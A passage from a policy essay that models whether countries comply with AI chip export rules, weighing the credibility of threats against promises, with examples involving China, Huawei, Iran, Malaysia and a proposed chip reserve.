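A firmer threat lowers d and a firmer promise raises q. Each percentage point of either adds the same amount to the right-hand side.

In the earlier example, access is worth $6 billion more than the substitute and the rule costs $3 billion. If enforcement is perfect, so that d is zero, but the country thinks obeying gives it only a 40 per cent chance of being supplied, obeying is worth $2.4 billion. That is less than the rule costs, so it refuses. If smuggling gives it a 30 per cent chance of getting the chips anyway, but it is 90 per cent sure the coalition will keep its promise to supply it, obeying is worth $3.6 billion. It then complies, even though the threat is much weaker.

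If a target expects to be denied the input whether or not it complies, q equals d and the right-hand side is zero. No rule is then worth obeying, and the only sensible response is to smuggle, stockpile and build a substitute. Huawei has been in this position since 2019.

A country may stop complying when a promise made to it fails, as Iran did. International inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal when the United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) argues more generally that rivals concede less than friends do because they expect further conflict and fear that the other side will use any concession against them later.

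This also complicates American efforts to sell chips to China again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced the presumption that officials would refuse licences for chips such as the H200 with case-by-case review. Washington approved sales to ten large Chinese companies in May, but the deals stalled because Chinese regulators had not cleared them, according to Forkast. Beijing may have wanted to protect Huawei's market, or doubted that the supply would last, since Washington had already cut it off several times. In either case, Washington gained little from an offer it could withdraw at any moment.

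Third countries have more reason to trust the promise of access in return for compliance. G42, for example, dropped its Chinese suppliers and got its chips. But these countries also watch how the United States treats its friends. Samsung and SK hynix, the South Korean memory makers, used to have standing permission to bring American tools into their Chinese factories. Introl reports that they now need a new licence every year. Singapore still needs licences even though it investigated Megaspeed and joined Pax Silica.

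A coalition that wants to keep chips from China and also get Malaysia to follow its rules must convince China that it will be refused whatever it does, and Malaysia that it will be supplied if it complies. These aims conflict in practice because chips sold to Malaysia under a generous promise may end up in China. If officials respond by making every sale discretionary, they lower d a little and q a great deal.

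The nuclear suppliers' experience suggests one way to make a promise believable. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that follow the rules but can't buy fuel on the market. These countries can rely on the reserve without trusting any single supplier. A stockpile of AI chips would be a poorer guarantee because chips, unlike uranium, lose value in storage. At current growth rates, the relative computing power of chips set aside today would fall to about a sixth of its present level within two years. A country would therefore need a binding claim on future chips.
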